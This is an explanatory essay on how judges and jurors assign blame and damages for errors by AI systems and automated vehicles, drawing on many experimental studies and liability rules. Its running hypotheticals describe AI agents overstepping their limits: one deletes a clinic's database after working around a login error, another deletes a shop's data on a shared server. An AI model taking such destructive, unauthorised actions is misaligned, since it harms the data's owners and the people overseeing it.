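If Brad had been driving, jurors would see him in the witness box, where he might cry, apologise and describe the flash of light, or be rude and change his story. For a software error, the maker would send an engineer with sensor logs and charts. The plaintiff's lawyer would ask why nobody had tested the car near mirrored buildings, and the company's lawyer would call an expert to explain how many crashes the technology prevents. Rachlinski and Wistrich note that this kind of defence might help the company, but that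 earlier research gives defendants little reason to rely on it. A vignette that replaces "driver's eyes" with "sensors" contains none of this evidence, which could push a verdict in either direction.

What the taxi did after the crash might matter too, but the judges were not told whether it stopped. A separate study that Rachlinski and Wistrich discuss found that people expect an automated car to stop, record the accident and call the police, and that its behaviour after a collision substantially affects how they judge the crash itself. A jury might likewise judge an AI agent less harshly if it reported the deletion immediately and stopped work than if it kept working through its list of old test files.

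Participants in these studies also decided alone, while jurors have to agree. Franklin and colleagues argue that social influence could turn small individual differences into large collective ones. In the judges' study, for example, 67% put at least half of the fault on the company when software was driving and 51% when a person was. If seven such people voted independently and the majority decided, they would put at least half of the fault on the company about 83% of the time in the software version and 52% in the human version. The difference would grow from 16 percentage points to 31.

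Real jurors, however, deliberate before they vote, and one might persuade the others by pointing out that the woman was looking at her phone whichever car hit her. Judges often have to write down their reasons, which Rachlinski and Wistrich hope would expose an indefensible bias. But in their earlier research on judges' intuitions, giving reasons made no difference.

Finally, the awards in a vignette are hypothetical. A judge who writes "$1,000,000" on a conference questionnaire does not have to defend the figure on appeal, and no taxi company has to pay it. This could make awards larger in both the human-driver and driverless versions without changing the difference between them. But it could also exaggerate the difference, if people are more willing to act on a vague dislike of driverless cars when nobody has to pay.

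## Why people judge machine and human errors differently

Psychologists have several explanations for why a juror might judge an AI agent more harshly than an engineer for deleting the same database. If jurors are harsher because agents are new, the difference should fade as people get used to them. But if they are harsher because a company had months to test its agent, while the engineer had only a moment to think, the harsher judgment may be justified.

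### Higher expectations

Most people have mistyped a command or missed a turning, so jurors can easily imagine making the engineer's mistake. Software does not get tired or distracted, so jurors may take its failure as a sign that something is wrong with it. Rachlinski and Wistrich, who ran the taxi experiments with judges, cite a study in which people would feel comfortable with driverless cars only if the cars were four to five times as safe as human drivers.

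If expectations are the cause, people should blame a human more than a machine for errors they expect a human to avoid. This fits the case of the car that hit pedestrians in front of a stopped bus, where people blamed a human driver more. The difference should also shrink when people learn that a machine is no safer than a person. The judges read that self-driving and ordinary cars had similar accident rates, and they still put more fault on the company when software was driving. However, every judge read this, so the experiment can't show whether the difference would otherwise have been larger, and some judges may not have believed it.

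### Algorithm aversion

People may also lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a commuter who dismisses their own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake.

In their first study, 361 people predicted how well MBA students would do, and learned that a statistical model could make the same predictions. Some saw how accurate 15 of the model's predictions were, some saw how accurate their own were, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own predictions.

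Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. For people's own predictions, the corresponding figures were 2.70 and 2.47, a difference that could be due to chance. People also became less willing to rely on the model when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so vanity does not fully explain their reluctance. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better.

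These studies measured trust, not blame. Nobody was hurt, and participants only chose whose predictions to use next. The veterinary clinic's owner might never use an AI agent again and still believe the software company had taken reasonable care.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. A review cited by Rachlinski and Wistrich found an aversion to algorithms in medical, business and driving decisions, but a preference for them in tasks such as forecasting which songs will be popular. This pattern is bad for defendants, because wrong diagnoses and car crashes are much more likely to lead to lawsuits than errors in forecasting songs.

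### Intentions and outcomes

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues asked 5,904 people in the United States to judge dozens of short scenarios. Each scenario had a human version and a machine version, and the researchers randomly assigned people to one. In one set, either a politician or an algorithm had to decide how to respond to a tsunami. When a risky attempt to save everyone failed, people judged the decision as more harmful and less morally correct if the algorithm had made it. When the decision was a compromise, they judged the politician and the algorithm almost equally. Hidalgo and colleagues think people gave the politician credit for trying to do the right thing but saw the algorithm as defective.

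They conclude that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". To describe the pattern, they fitted an equation to more than 27,000 responses, in which people had rated each action's harm (H), intention (I) and wrongness (W). With each rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the equation is

W = constant + B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI.

| Who acted | B₁ (harm) | B₂ (intention) | B₃ (harm × intention) |
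|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

As harm goes from 0 to 1, wrongness rises by B₁ + B₃I. In a pure accident (I = 0), the increase is 0.345 for a machine and 0.182 for a person, so harm counts almost twice as much against the machine. For a fully intentional act (I = 1), the increase is 0.648 for a machine and 0.695 for a person, so harm counts slightly more against the person.

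The slogan is therefore too strong, because intention affects how people judge machines too. The equation is also only a rough guide. It explains less than half of the variation in the ratings, and it treats harm and intention as fixed for each scenario, although people rated both differently depending on whether a human or a machine had acted. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that treating them as fixed is a "heroic assumption".

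In the clinic's case, the equation suggests that jurors would judge the agent more harshly than an engineer who had deleted the database by accident. But the agent issued the command to get around a login error, so some jurors might see the command as deliberate. If they also saw an engineer's identical command as deliberate, most of the difference in how harshly they judged the two would disappear.

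### Less outrage at discrimination

If people judge humans by their intentions, they should judge a human more harshly than a machine when the motive seems bad. As this predicts, Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judged a cleaner who cleaned a bathroom floor with an old national flag more harshly than a robot that did the same.

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, tested the idea on hiring. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm gave them lower ratings than men. Among 770 people, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm had discriminated and 73 when the specialist had. They also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, and the difference in outrage disappeared once the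 researchers controlled for this.

The researchers began with 240 participants and added more when the difference in outrage was not statistically significant. They disclosed this, but adding participants after a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely. Five further studies, including one with 1,503 people in the UK, found the same pattern, which is reassuring.

In another experiment, the researchers varied who had written the algorithm. When its programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, outrage averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as the 5.85 for a human. When they worked for a company run by women that paid men and women equally, outrage averaged 4.96. This supports the idea that perceived prejudice causes outrage, though some participants may simply have been angry at the sexist company.

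These results seem to conflict with the RAND survey, in which far more people objected to a job rejection when an algorithm made the decision. A third experiment by Bigman and colleagues helps explain the difference. Before participants learned of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a person. When they learned that the company had discriminated, their outrage increased less if an algorithm was responsible. People can therefore object to the use of an algorithm and still be less angry about discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

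Bigman and colleagues also asked 225 men about a lawsuit for intentional discrimination, after explaining that the law required proof of intent. Agreement that the company was liable averaged 49 points out of 100 when an algorithm had discriminated and 67 when a person had. Using an algorithm does not necessarily protect an employer from liability, however, because some claims, such as the disparate impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, do not require proof of intent.

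Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 people, in which participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way. Bigman also worked on the research it contradicts. Until researchers can explain the contradiction, an employer's lawyer shouldn't count on jurors to be lenient about a discriminatory algorithm.

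### Strange errors, betrayal and unnatural causes

Machines sometimes make errors that almost no person would make. When something unusual causes harm, people can easily imagine the normal course of events in which nobody got hurt, so the harm seems more avoidable. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite research showing that jurors blame a doctor more if a bad outcome follows an unconventional treatment. Jurors might likewise judge a self-driving car especially harshly if it drives into a pale trailer in plain view.

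This cannot fully explain the judges' decisions, because the same flash of light caused the error in both versions. A driverless taxi was still a novelty, however. A more direct test would compare two errors by the same machine, only one of which a person might plausibly make.

"Betrayal aversion" is the tendency to react more strongly when something meant to protect people harms them. In one of the studies that Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, students awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a defective fire alarm had caused a fire than when a defective refrigerator had. Companies that sell AI as a safety feature should therefore expect especially strong anger when it fails. For example, an agent that deleted a clinic's records would probably provoke more anger if it had been sold to protect them from accidental deletion than if it had been sold to clear out old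 test files. Betrayal aversion explains the taxi results less convincingly, because the judges read that the driverless cars were no safer than ordinary ones.

People also tend to prefer natural things to artificial ones, even when there is no practical difference. In another experiment, they rated 15 deaths from sulphur dioxide as less serious if the gas came from a volcano than from a factory. Rachlinski and Wistrich see a striking similarity to their own finding that judges awarded more for the same injury when software had caused it. But a factory has an owner who may have been careless, which gives people another reason to react more strongly. A preference for natural things also may not explain the judges' awards, since a taxi with a human driver is not very natural either.

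News coverage may make machine accidents seem more common than they are. The first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016, received far more attention than any of the other 40,200 American road deaths that year. Dislike of corporations could also make people judge machine errors more harshly, but it does not easily explain the judges' decisions, because the same taxi company was the defendant in both versions.

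### Whether seeing a mind raises blame

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds often distinguish between agency (the ability to think and plan) and experience (the ability to feel). People generally see less of both in algorithms than in humans. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo's *Why people judge humans differently from machines?* starts from the theory that people will therefore treat a human-like robot more as they would treat a person. This could make people more forgiving of the robot after an accident but angrier with it after discrimination.

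Bigman and colleagues gave 737 people one of two descriptions of the same hiring algorithm, which had discriminated against women. One description compared it to a human member of a hiring committee who develops personal tastes and opinions, and the other called it a mathematical process. People who read the human-like description rated the algorithm as more prejudiced (60 out of 100, compared with 46), but average outrage was 52 in both groups. The researchers think two effects cancelled out. People were angrier because the algorithm seemed more prejudiced, but they may have trusted or forgiven it more because it seemed human.

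This is relevant to Danaher's concern that manufacturers might make robots seem human to deflect blame from themselves. The experiment does not settle whether that would work, because it measured outrage at the discrimination, not at the manufacturer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* describes another study, which used vignettes based on real AI failures. When the failure was a moral violation, people thought the AI had done something more wrong, but they did not think the same of its programmers, its users or the organisation behind it.

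People may blame a machine without believing that it has feelings. Under a theory by Bertram Malle and others, blame for an unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 50 people rated an AI system's ability to foresee a bad outcome at 68 on average, and its user's at 38. Jurors who credit the clinic's agent with that much foresight might blame it even if they are sure it feels nothing.

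### Telling bias from good reason

Not every difference in how people judge humans and machines is a bias. Suppose two cases are the same except that a person acts in one and a machine in the other. Judging them differently is justified only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The answer to the legal question depends on a particular fact.
2. That fact differs between the two cases.

If either condition fails, the difference is a bias. Even if both hold, people may still overreact to the fact.

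Fault depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the facts relevant to that can differ between human and machine errors. A driver blinded by a flash of light has about a second to react, but engineers have months to test a car near mirrored buildings. A software flaw also affects every copy, so a $30,000 fix that is not worth making to prevent one $10,000 injury is worth making if the flaw would otherwise cause ten. The manufacturer can then update the whole fleet, while retraining one driver does not improve the others.

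These reasons are strong in a claim against a manufacturer, but the defendant in the judges' experiment was a taxi company, and nothing in the case suggested that it had designed the software. A taxi company can choose which cars to buy and where to use them, but it usually cannot change their software. The extra fault judges assigned to the company is therefore harder to justify than it would be for a manufacturer.

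The larger awards for pain and suffering fail the test, because the injury was the same in both versions. The months engineers had for testing do not increase the victim's neck pain. The number of cars with the same flaw does not justify a larger award either, because anyone else the flaw injures can bring a separate claim. If the first victim were also compensated for those future injuries, the company would pay for them twice.

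Rachlinski and Wistrich consider two other explanations for the larger awards. Human drivers often brake just before a crash, so the judges may have assumed that the driverless taxi was going faster. But speed should affect compensation only if it makes the injury worse, and the injury was the same in both cases. The judges may also have wanted to punish the company. Mock jurors sometimes increase compensatory damages to punish a defendant, but the law provides punitive damages for that. A victim who developed a lasting fear of driverless cars could reasonably receive more, but the man in this case made no such claim.

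Members of the public also see the same harm as worse when a machine causes it. In one of Hidalgo and colleagues' scenarios, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. People rated the accident as more harmful if the car was driverless. In a study by Peng Liu and others, which Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, people assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car's automated system even when someone else had caused the crash. That judgment is hard to justify, because the car had done nothing wrong.

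The lower liability ratings for a discriminatory algorithm can be justified, because the claim required proof of intent and people reasonably saw less intent in an algorithm. The same leniency would be a bias in a disparate impact case, which does not require proof of intent. Bigman and colleagues do not consider the weaker outrage irrational either, since algorithms may be less likely than people to discriminate unfairly.

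### What makes the difference smaller

The best evidence comes from the crash investigation experiment, in which the initial difference in blame disappeared as people learned more. One likely reason is that they no longer had to guess intentions and effort from whether a person or the car was driving.

Safety statistics have been less effective. The judges still treated the two taxis differently when they had them. In the forecasting studies, people who had watched the model outperform them were still less willing to use it than people who had never seen its results. Statistics showing that driverless cars crash less often may help a defendant, but they probably will not be enough without evidence about the particular crash.

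Judges with more experience on the bench showed a smaller difference in damages between the two taxis, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The analysis looked at experience of judging, not of AI, and Rachlinski and Wistrich had to exclude newly appointed Texas judges from it.

Knowing about AI seems to change whom people blame. Bigman and colleagues found that, among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI tended to be less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, but not when a person did. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), more experienced users often blamed an AI's bad behavior on the human for writing unclear prompts. Jurors who use AI agents every day might judge the clinic's agent less harshly and pay more attention to what the engineer typed.

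*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people also become more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly. This is again evidence about trust, not blame. If the engineer had been able to edit the agent's commands before they ran, the company's staff might have felt more comfortable using the agent, but a jury would also have asked why the engineer had not stopped the deletion.

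## Who is blamed when a person and a machine decide together

The experiments with taxis and hiring software mostly compared a person acting alone with a machine acting alone. In practice the two often share a decision, as when an engineer approves an AI agent's commands or a doctor reads a scan that software has already checked. If the result is bad, a jury has to compare the two, and the person may have had much less control than their job title implies.

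*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its best-known name. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

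### Pilots, plant operators and a safety driver

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, which made the plane stall. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped at the steepest angles, because the computer treated the readings as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, and mentioned much lower down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

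Elish describes a similar reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which newspapers blamed on human error. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and the control room had no direct gauge that would have shown them their mistake.

Her most recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, did not work while Uber's software was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Avery reports in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* that a grand jury later indicted the driver for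 negligent homicide.

Formal rules can also push blame toward the person. U.S. aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, while an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over.

These cases show that people blamed the operators, but not that they blamed them too much. The Air France pilots did make a fatal mistake, and they had enough height to recover from it. Elish also discusses a case in which the press blamed the computer. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about it. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and used a few famous accidents.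 To find out whether people favour the machine, researchers have to compare cases in which the person and the machine make the same mistake.

### When both drivers make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies of a car that killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who monitored the primary driver and could override it. Either could be a person or a machine. In one kind of crash, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the primary driver headed towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver did not intervene, so both were at fault.

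When only the secondary driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver heavily, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the machine.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 786 | 16.9 |
| Repeat of the first study | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
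| Crash described in a realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Newspaper article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The difference arose largely because participants were lenient towards the machine. In the first study, they gave a machine in the primary role 57 points for blame and causation if its backup was a person, but 68 if its backup was another machine, although it made the same mistake in both cases. Participants rated each driver separately, so they could blame the machine less without blaming the person more, whereas Elish's metaphor implies that blame moves from the machine to the human.

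Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too easy on manufacturers when both drivers err, and that regulators may therefore have to set the safety standards. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when carmakers largely escaped liability for injured occupants because people attributed crashes to bad driving. The national sample gives this comparison little support. A gap of 2.6 points is statistically reliable with 2,000 people, but it would hardly change a verdict. The larger concern is that people blame a machine less when it has a human partner. The national study did not test this because both of its cars had a human partner.

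### After the machine hands over control

Avery studied handoffs, in which a machine passes control to a person. People tend to perform badly when they take over, perhaps because they have stopped paying attention, lost practice or come to trust the machine too much.

In the first experiment, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read about 16 accidents in semi-autonomous cars. In each one, the AI had told the driver to take over before the crash. Conditions ranged from a slightly congested road to a torrential rainstorm, and the crash came anywhere from moments to half an hour or more later. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5, and no accident averaged more than 28.

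Jurors might hesitate to blame software but be willing to blame the people behind it, so Avery asked another group of 30 to choose between the driver and the AI's developers, and a further 30 to choose between the driver and the company that created the AI. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, respectively. Another 35 people gave much the same answers about fault, blame, proximate cause and legal liability, which courts treat as different questions.

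These results look much more extreme than those of Awad and colleagues, but the stories were different. Avery's participants read that the AI had proved reliable in testing and on real roads. A driver who has been at the wheel for half an hour also has a good deal of control, so is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. Avery thought many of the stories suggested that the AI's process was the cause, but participants may have disagreed.

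Avery's second experiment is more convincing because it includes a human comparison. In its scenario, a court adviser recommends bail of $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery, when $5,000 would be more usual, and the judge, who makes the decision, agrees. The man cannot pay and spends significant time in jail before the charges are dismissed. Researchers later conclude that the decision possibly resulted from racial bias. The adviser was an AI for half of the 130 participants and a human expert for the others.

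Ratings of who was at fault, from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser), averaged 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a person. The judge's duties and the mistake were the same in both versions. The nine-point difference is moderate, and chance alone would produce one this large about 2% of the time.

Avery thinks people look for someone to blame who is capable of a moral wrong. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18. Higher ratings correlated with more fault, but may not have caused it. Some participants may reasonably have thought that a judge ought to check a computer's recommendation more carefully than an experienced colleague's.

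Another 80 people judged the AI version of the bail case. Half of them also read that research shows handoffs put the person taking over at a disadvantage. Their average was 49.4, almost exactly equal fault, compared with 38.3 for the other half. A judge's instructions or an expert witness might have a similar effect in court, but these participants were told plainly that handoffs set people up to fail, and a manufacturer's lawyer would dispute that.

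A driver's lawyer could also challenge the design of the handoff itself. Avery notes that the American Law Institute, in its summary of product liability law, prefers a reasonable safer design to a warning that inattentive users may miss. On that view, a car that relies on a bored driver to take over within seconds may be defectively designed. The manufacturer would reply that keeping the driver constantly alert would defeat much of the car's purpose.

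### A brain bleed that the software found

In medicine, by contrast, the software usually gives advice and a doctor makes the final decision. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment on such decisions in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Different groups read that the radiologist had used no AI, that the AI had also missed the bleed, or that the AI had found it. Some also learned how often the AI was wrong.

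| What the AI did | Found the radiologist liable | Found the radiologist liable after learning the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the bleed | 72.9% | 48.8% |
| Also missed the bleed | 50.0% | 34.0% |
| There was no AI | 56.3% | |

The researchers used a different error rate for each situation. The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's warnings that are false alarms. The false omission rate is the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Suppose the software checks 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed. It flags 45 of those 50 and also flags 45 healthy scans. The false discovery rate is

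45 ÷ 90 = 50%.

The other 910 scans get the all-clear, including five with a bleed, so the false omission rate is

5 ÷ 910 = 0.5%.

Both numbers come from the same software, and which one helps a radiologist depends on whether the radiologist agreed with the software. If half of all warnings are false alarms, ignoring one looks less careless. If an all-clear is almost always right, a bleed that both the software and the radiologist missed was probably hard to see.

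Bernstein explains this by saying that people tend to think of AI as magic, and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes. That fits the first situation well, where the radiologist disagreed with the AI, but it is less obvious why evidence of the AI's mistakes should help a radiologist who agreed with it.

In the second lawsuit, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. This delayed treatment for cancer, and the patient died. Giving jurors the error rates did not significantly change the result in this case. A defence lawyer can therefore reasonably ask to present the rates, but can't count on them to win the case.

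### Whether jurors are right to count the warning

The gap between 72.9% and 56.3% does not prove that jurors are biased against doctors who disagree with machines, because a warning is evidence that the patient has a bleed. In the example with 1,000 scans, a flag from the software raises the chance of a bleed from 5% to 50%. Even though half of the warnings are false, a reasonable radiologist would look again at a flagged scan and might ask a colleague to do so too. Ignoring the warning may therefore be careless in a way that missing the bleed without a warning is not.

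It is harder to say how much weight the warning deserves. If 95% of warnings were false alarms, a flag would be weak evidence, and participants who weren't given an error rate could not know how reliable the software's warnings were. Those who learned the rate may have overcorrected. They found the radiologist liable for dismissing a correct warning 48.8% of the time, slightly less often than other participants did when there was no warning.

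In a follow-up study published in March 2026, the same research group tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which used the same brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked at it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Each time, the radiologist saw no bleed.

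AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of the 142 people (74.7%) who read about a radiologist who looked once sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read about one who looked twice. The lower figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study for a radiologist who had no AI. Looking twice is better evidence of care than looking once, and the researchers had told participants that radiologists must use the care and skill ordinary in their profession.

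Reading the scan first without AI may also make the diagnosis more accurate. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' view that this should keep the software's answer from anchoring the radiologist's own. But it takes longer, and a hurried first reading would look reassuring on the record while involving little independent thought. Nobody has tested whether reading the scan twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the bleed.

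### Accepting or rejecting an unusual dose

Doctors can reject an AI's choice of treatment as well as its warnings about what a scan shows. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. The analysis included 1,356 Americans, who rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

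Many legal scholars had expected doctors to be safest from liability when they gave the standard treatment, whatever the AI recommended. That would discourage doctors from using AI to tailor treatment to a patient.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors, collecting answers in 2023 and 2024. The doctors' answers are important because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

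| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

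In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. An American doctor who followed the AI's advice to give five times the standard dose therefore seemed more reasonable than one who rejected the AI's advice and gave the standard dose.

By 2023 the same two effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication, which is fair for the general pattern, but the AI's advice mattered only about a third as much. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, any difference between accepting and rejecting that advice could have been due to chance. The two experiments worded the question differently and recruited people through different companies, so the change does not necessarily mean that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

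The German public cared more about whether the dose was standard. German doctors were more lenient overall and gave similar ratings to a colleague who accepted the AI's advice, whichever dose it recommended. These doctors came from four academic hospitals and may be more used to new technology than the experts a court would appoint.

Hindsight could explain part of the AI's influence. Tobia and colleagues note that the AI's advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and correct when the doctor rejected it. Participants may have penalised the doctor who rejected the advice for missing a chance to avoid the harm, even though nobody could have known at the time which dose was right. The experiment also had no expert witnesses, who at a real trial would argue about whether the AI should have been trusted.

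### The incentive to agree with the machine

When a doctor overrules an AI and is right, no patient is injured and no one sues. Jurors therefore see only the cases in which the doctor was wrong to overrule it, which can make deferring to the AI legally safer even when it is worse for patients.

Suppose a doctor disagrees with the AI in 1,000 cases. Following its advice would harm ten patients, and overruling it would harm eight. Suppose also that every injured patient sues and that the percentages from the brain bleed study apply, so the doctor loses 50.0% of cases after agreeing with a mistaken AI and 72.9% after overruling a correct one. The doctor can expect to lose

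10 × 0.500 = 5.0 cases by following the AI, and 8 × 0.729 = 5.8 cases by overruling it.

Overruling the AI prevents harm to two patients but leads to more lost lawsuits. On these figures, a doctor who overrules the AI would have to reduce harm by almost a third to lose fewer lawsuits than one who follows it.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist can avoid that risk by ordering another scan, but the patient then goes through the anxiety and discomfort of tests that may be unnecessary. If the software flags 45 healthy people for every 45 with a bleed, a radiologist who never dismisses a warning will send all 45 healthy people for more tests.

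Drawing on the chemotherapy study, Stremitzer advised doctors in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* (2021) to use their judgement when AI recommends an unusual treatment, but to accept the recommendation when in doubt. He added that a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should not follow it, because avoiding harm also avoids the lawsuit. Given the 2020 results, this is sensible advice for an individual doctor, but the 2023 results give much less reason to accept an unusual recommendation when in doubt.

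Patients benefit when a doctor defers to an AI that is more accurate than the doctor, and the original fear was that the law would stop doctors from doing so. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, expect that doctors shielded from liability will rely on AI more, even when its advice is counterintuitive. But this protection works the same way whether the advice is good or bad.

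The problem may extend beyond medicine. Awad and colleagues mention suspicions that judges rely too heavily on risk scores when releasing defendants before trial, because some of the blame falls on the score if a defendant commits another crime. In Avery's bail experiment, however, participants blamed the judge more when the adviser was an AI. If that result is a good guide, those judges get less protection than they hope for.

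One possible response is to make the AI's manufacturer pay part of the damages. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a user who buys predictions from a manufacturer and decides how much thought to add. If the user knows how accurate the AI is, making the user pay for all the harm works best. The user will then pay more for an AI that prevents expensive mistakes, which gives the manufacturer a reason to make it accurate. But a user who overestimates the AI thinks too little before acting, and the manufacturer can profit from this. Moving some of the liability to the manufacturer can then improve the AI's accuracy and, under certain conditions, make the user more careful. The model covers harm to outsiders, so it is relevant to a doctor's patients, but it does not include jurors who penalise disagreement.

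The veterinary clinic's software company faces a similar choice about whether to require its engineer to approve every deletion. This would be a good precaution, but if the engineer approved the destructive command after 200 harmless ones that day, jurors might blame the engineer and be more lenient towards the agent and its developer. The company would gain little from this, because it has to pay for its engineer's carelessness anyway.

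## Dividing fault when the model cannot bear a share

How a jury divides fault matters much more to the victim when the user of an AI agent is an outsider with little money than when the user works for the company that runs the agent. Jurors may want to assign some of the fault to the AI itself. The law doesn't let them, so they have to assign that share to others, and they may assign part of it to the victim.

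Nguyen and colleagues wrote a case in which this could happen. An electronics shop and a restaurant share a server, which the shop's owner manages. The server's provider has twice emailed to recommend its free backups, and the shop owner has not set them up. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix the restaurant's slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds the shop's data. The AI finds the server full and deletes all order and delivery data more than a week old. Most of it belongs to the shop, which loses $100,000.

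### What a percentage point is worth

Suppose a jury puts 10% of the fault on the shop owner, 30% on the AI company and 60% on the restaurant owner. Under comparative fault, the shop owner is entitled to $90,000 of the $100,000 in damages. But if the restaurant owner is bankrupt, how much the shop owner collects depends on how the state divides liability between defendants.

| Rule | AI company pays | Shop owner bears |
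|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each defendant owes only its own share | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several liability: any defendant at fault can owe the whole award | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Modified joint and several liability: only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can owe the whole award | $30,000 | $70,000 |

Under the modified rule, a single percentage point of fault can greatly change what a defendant owes. The AI company would owe $50,000 if it bore 50% of the fault and the restaurant owner 40%, but $90,000 if the split were 51% and 39%.

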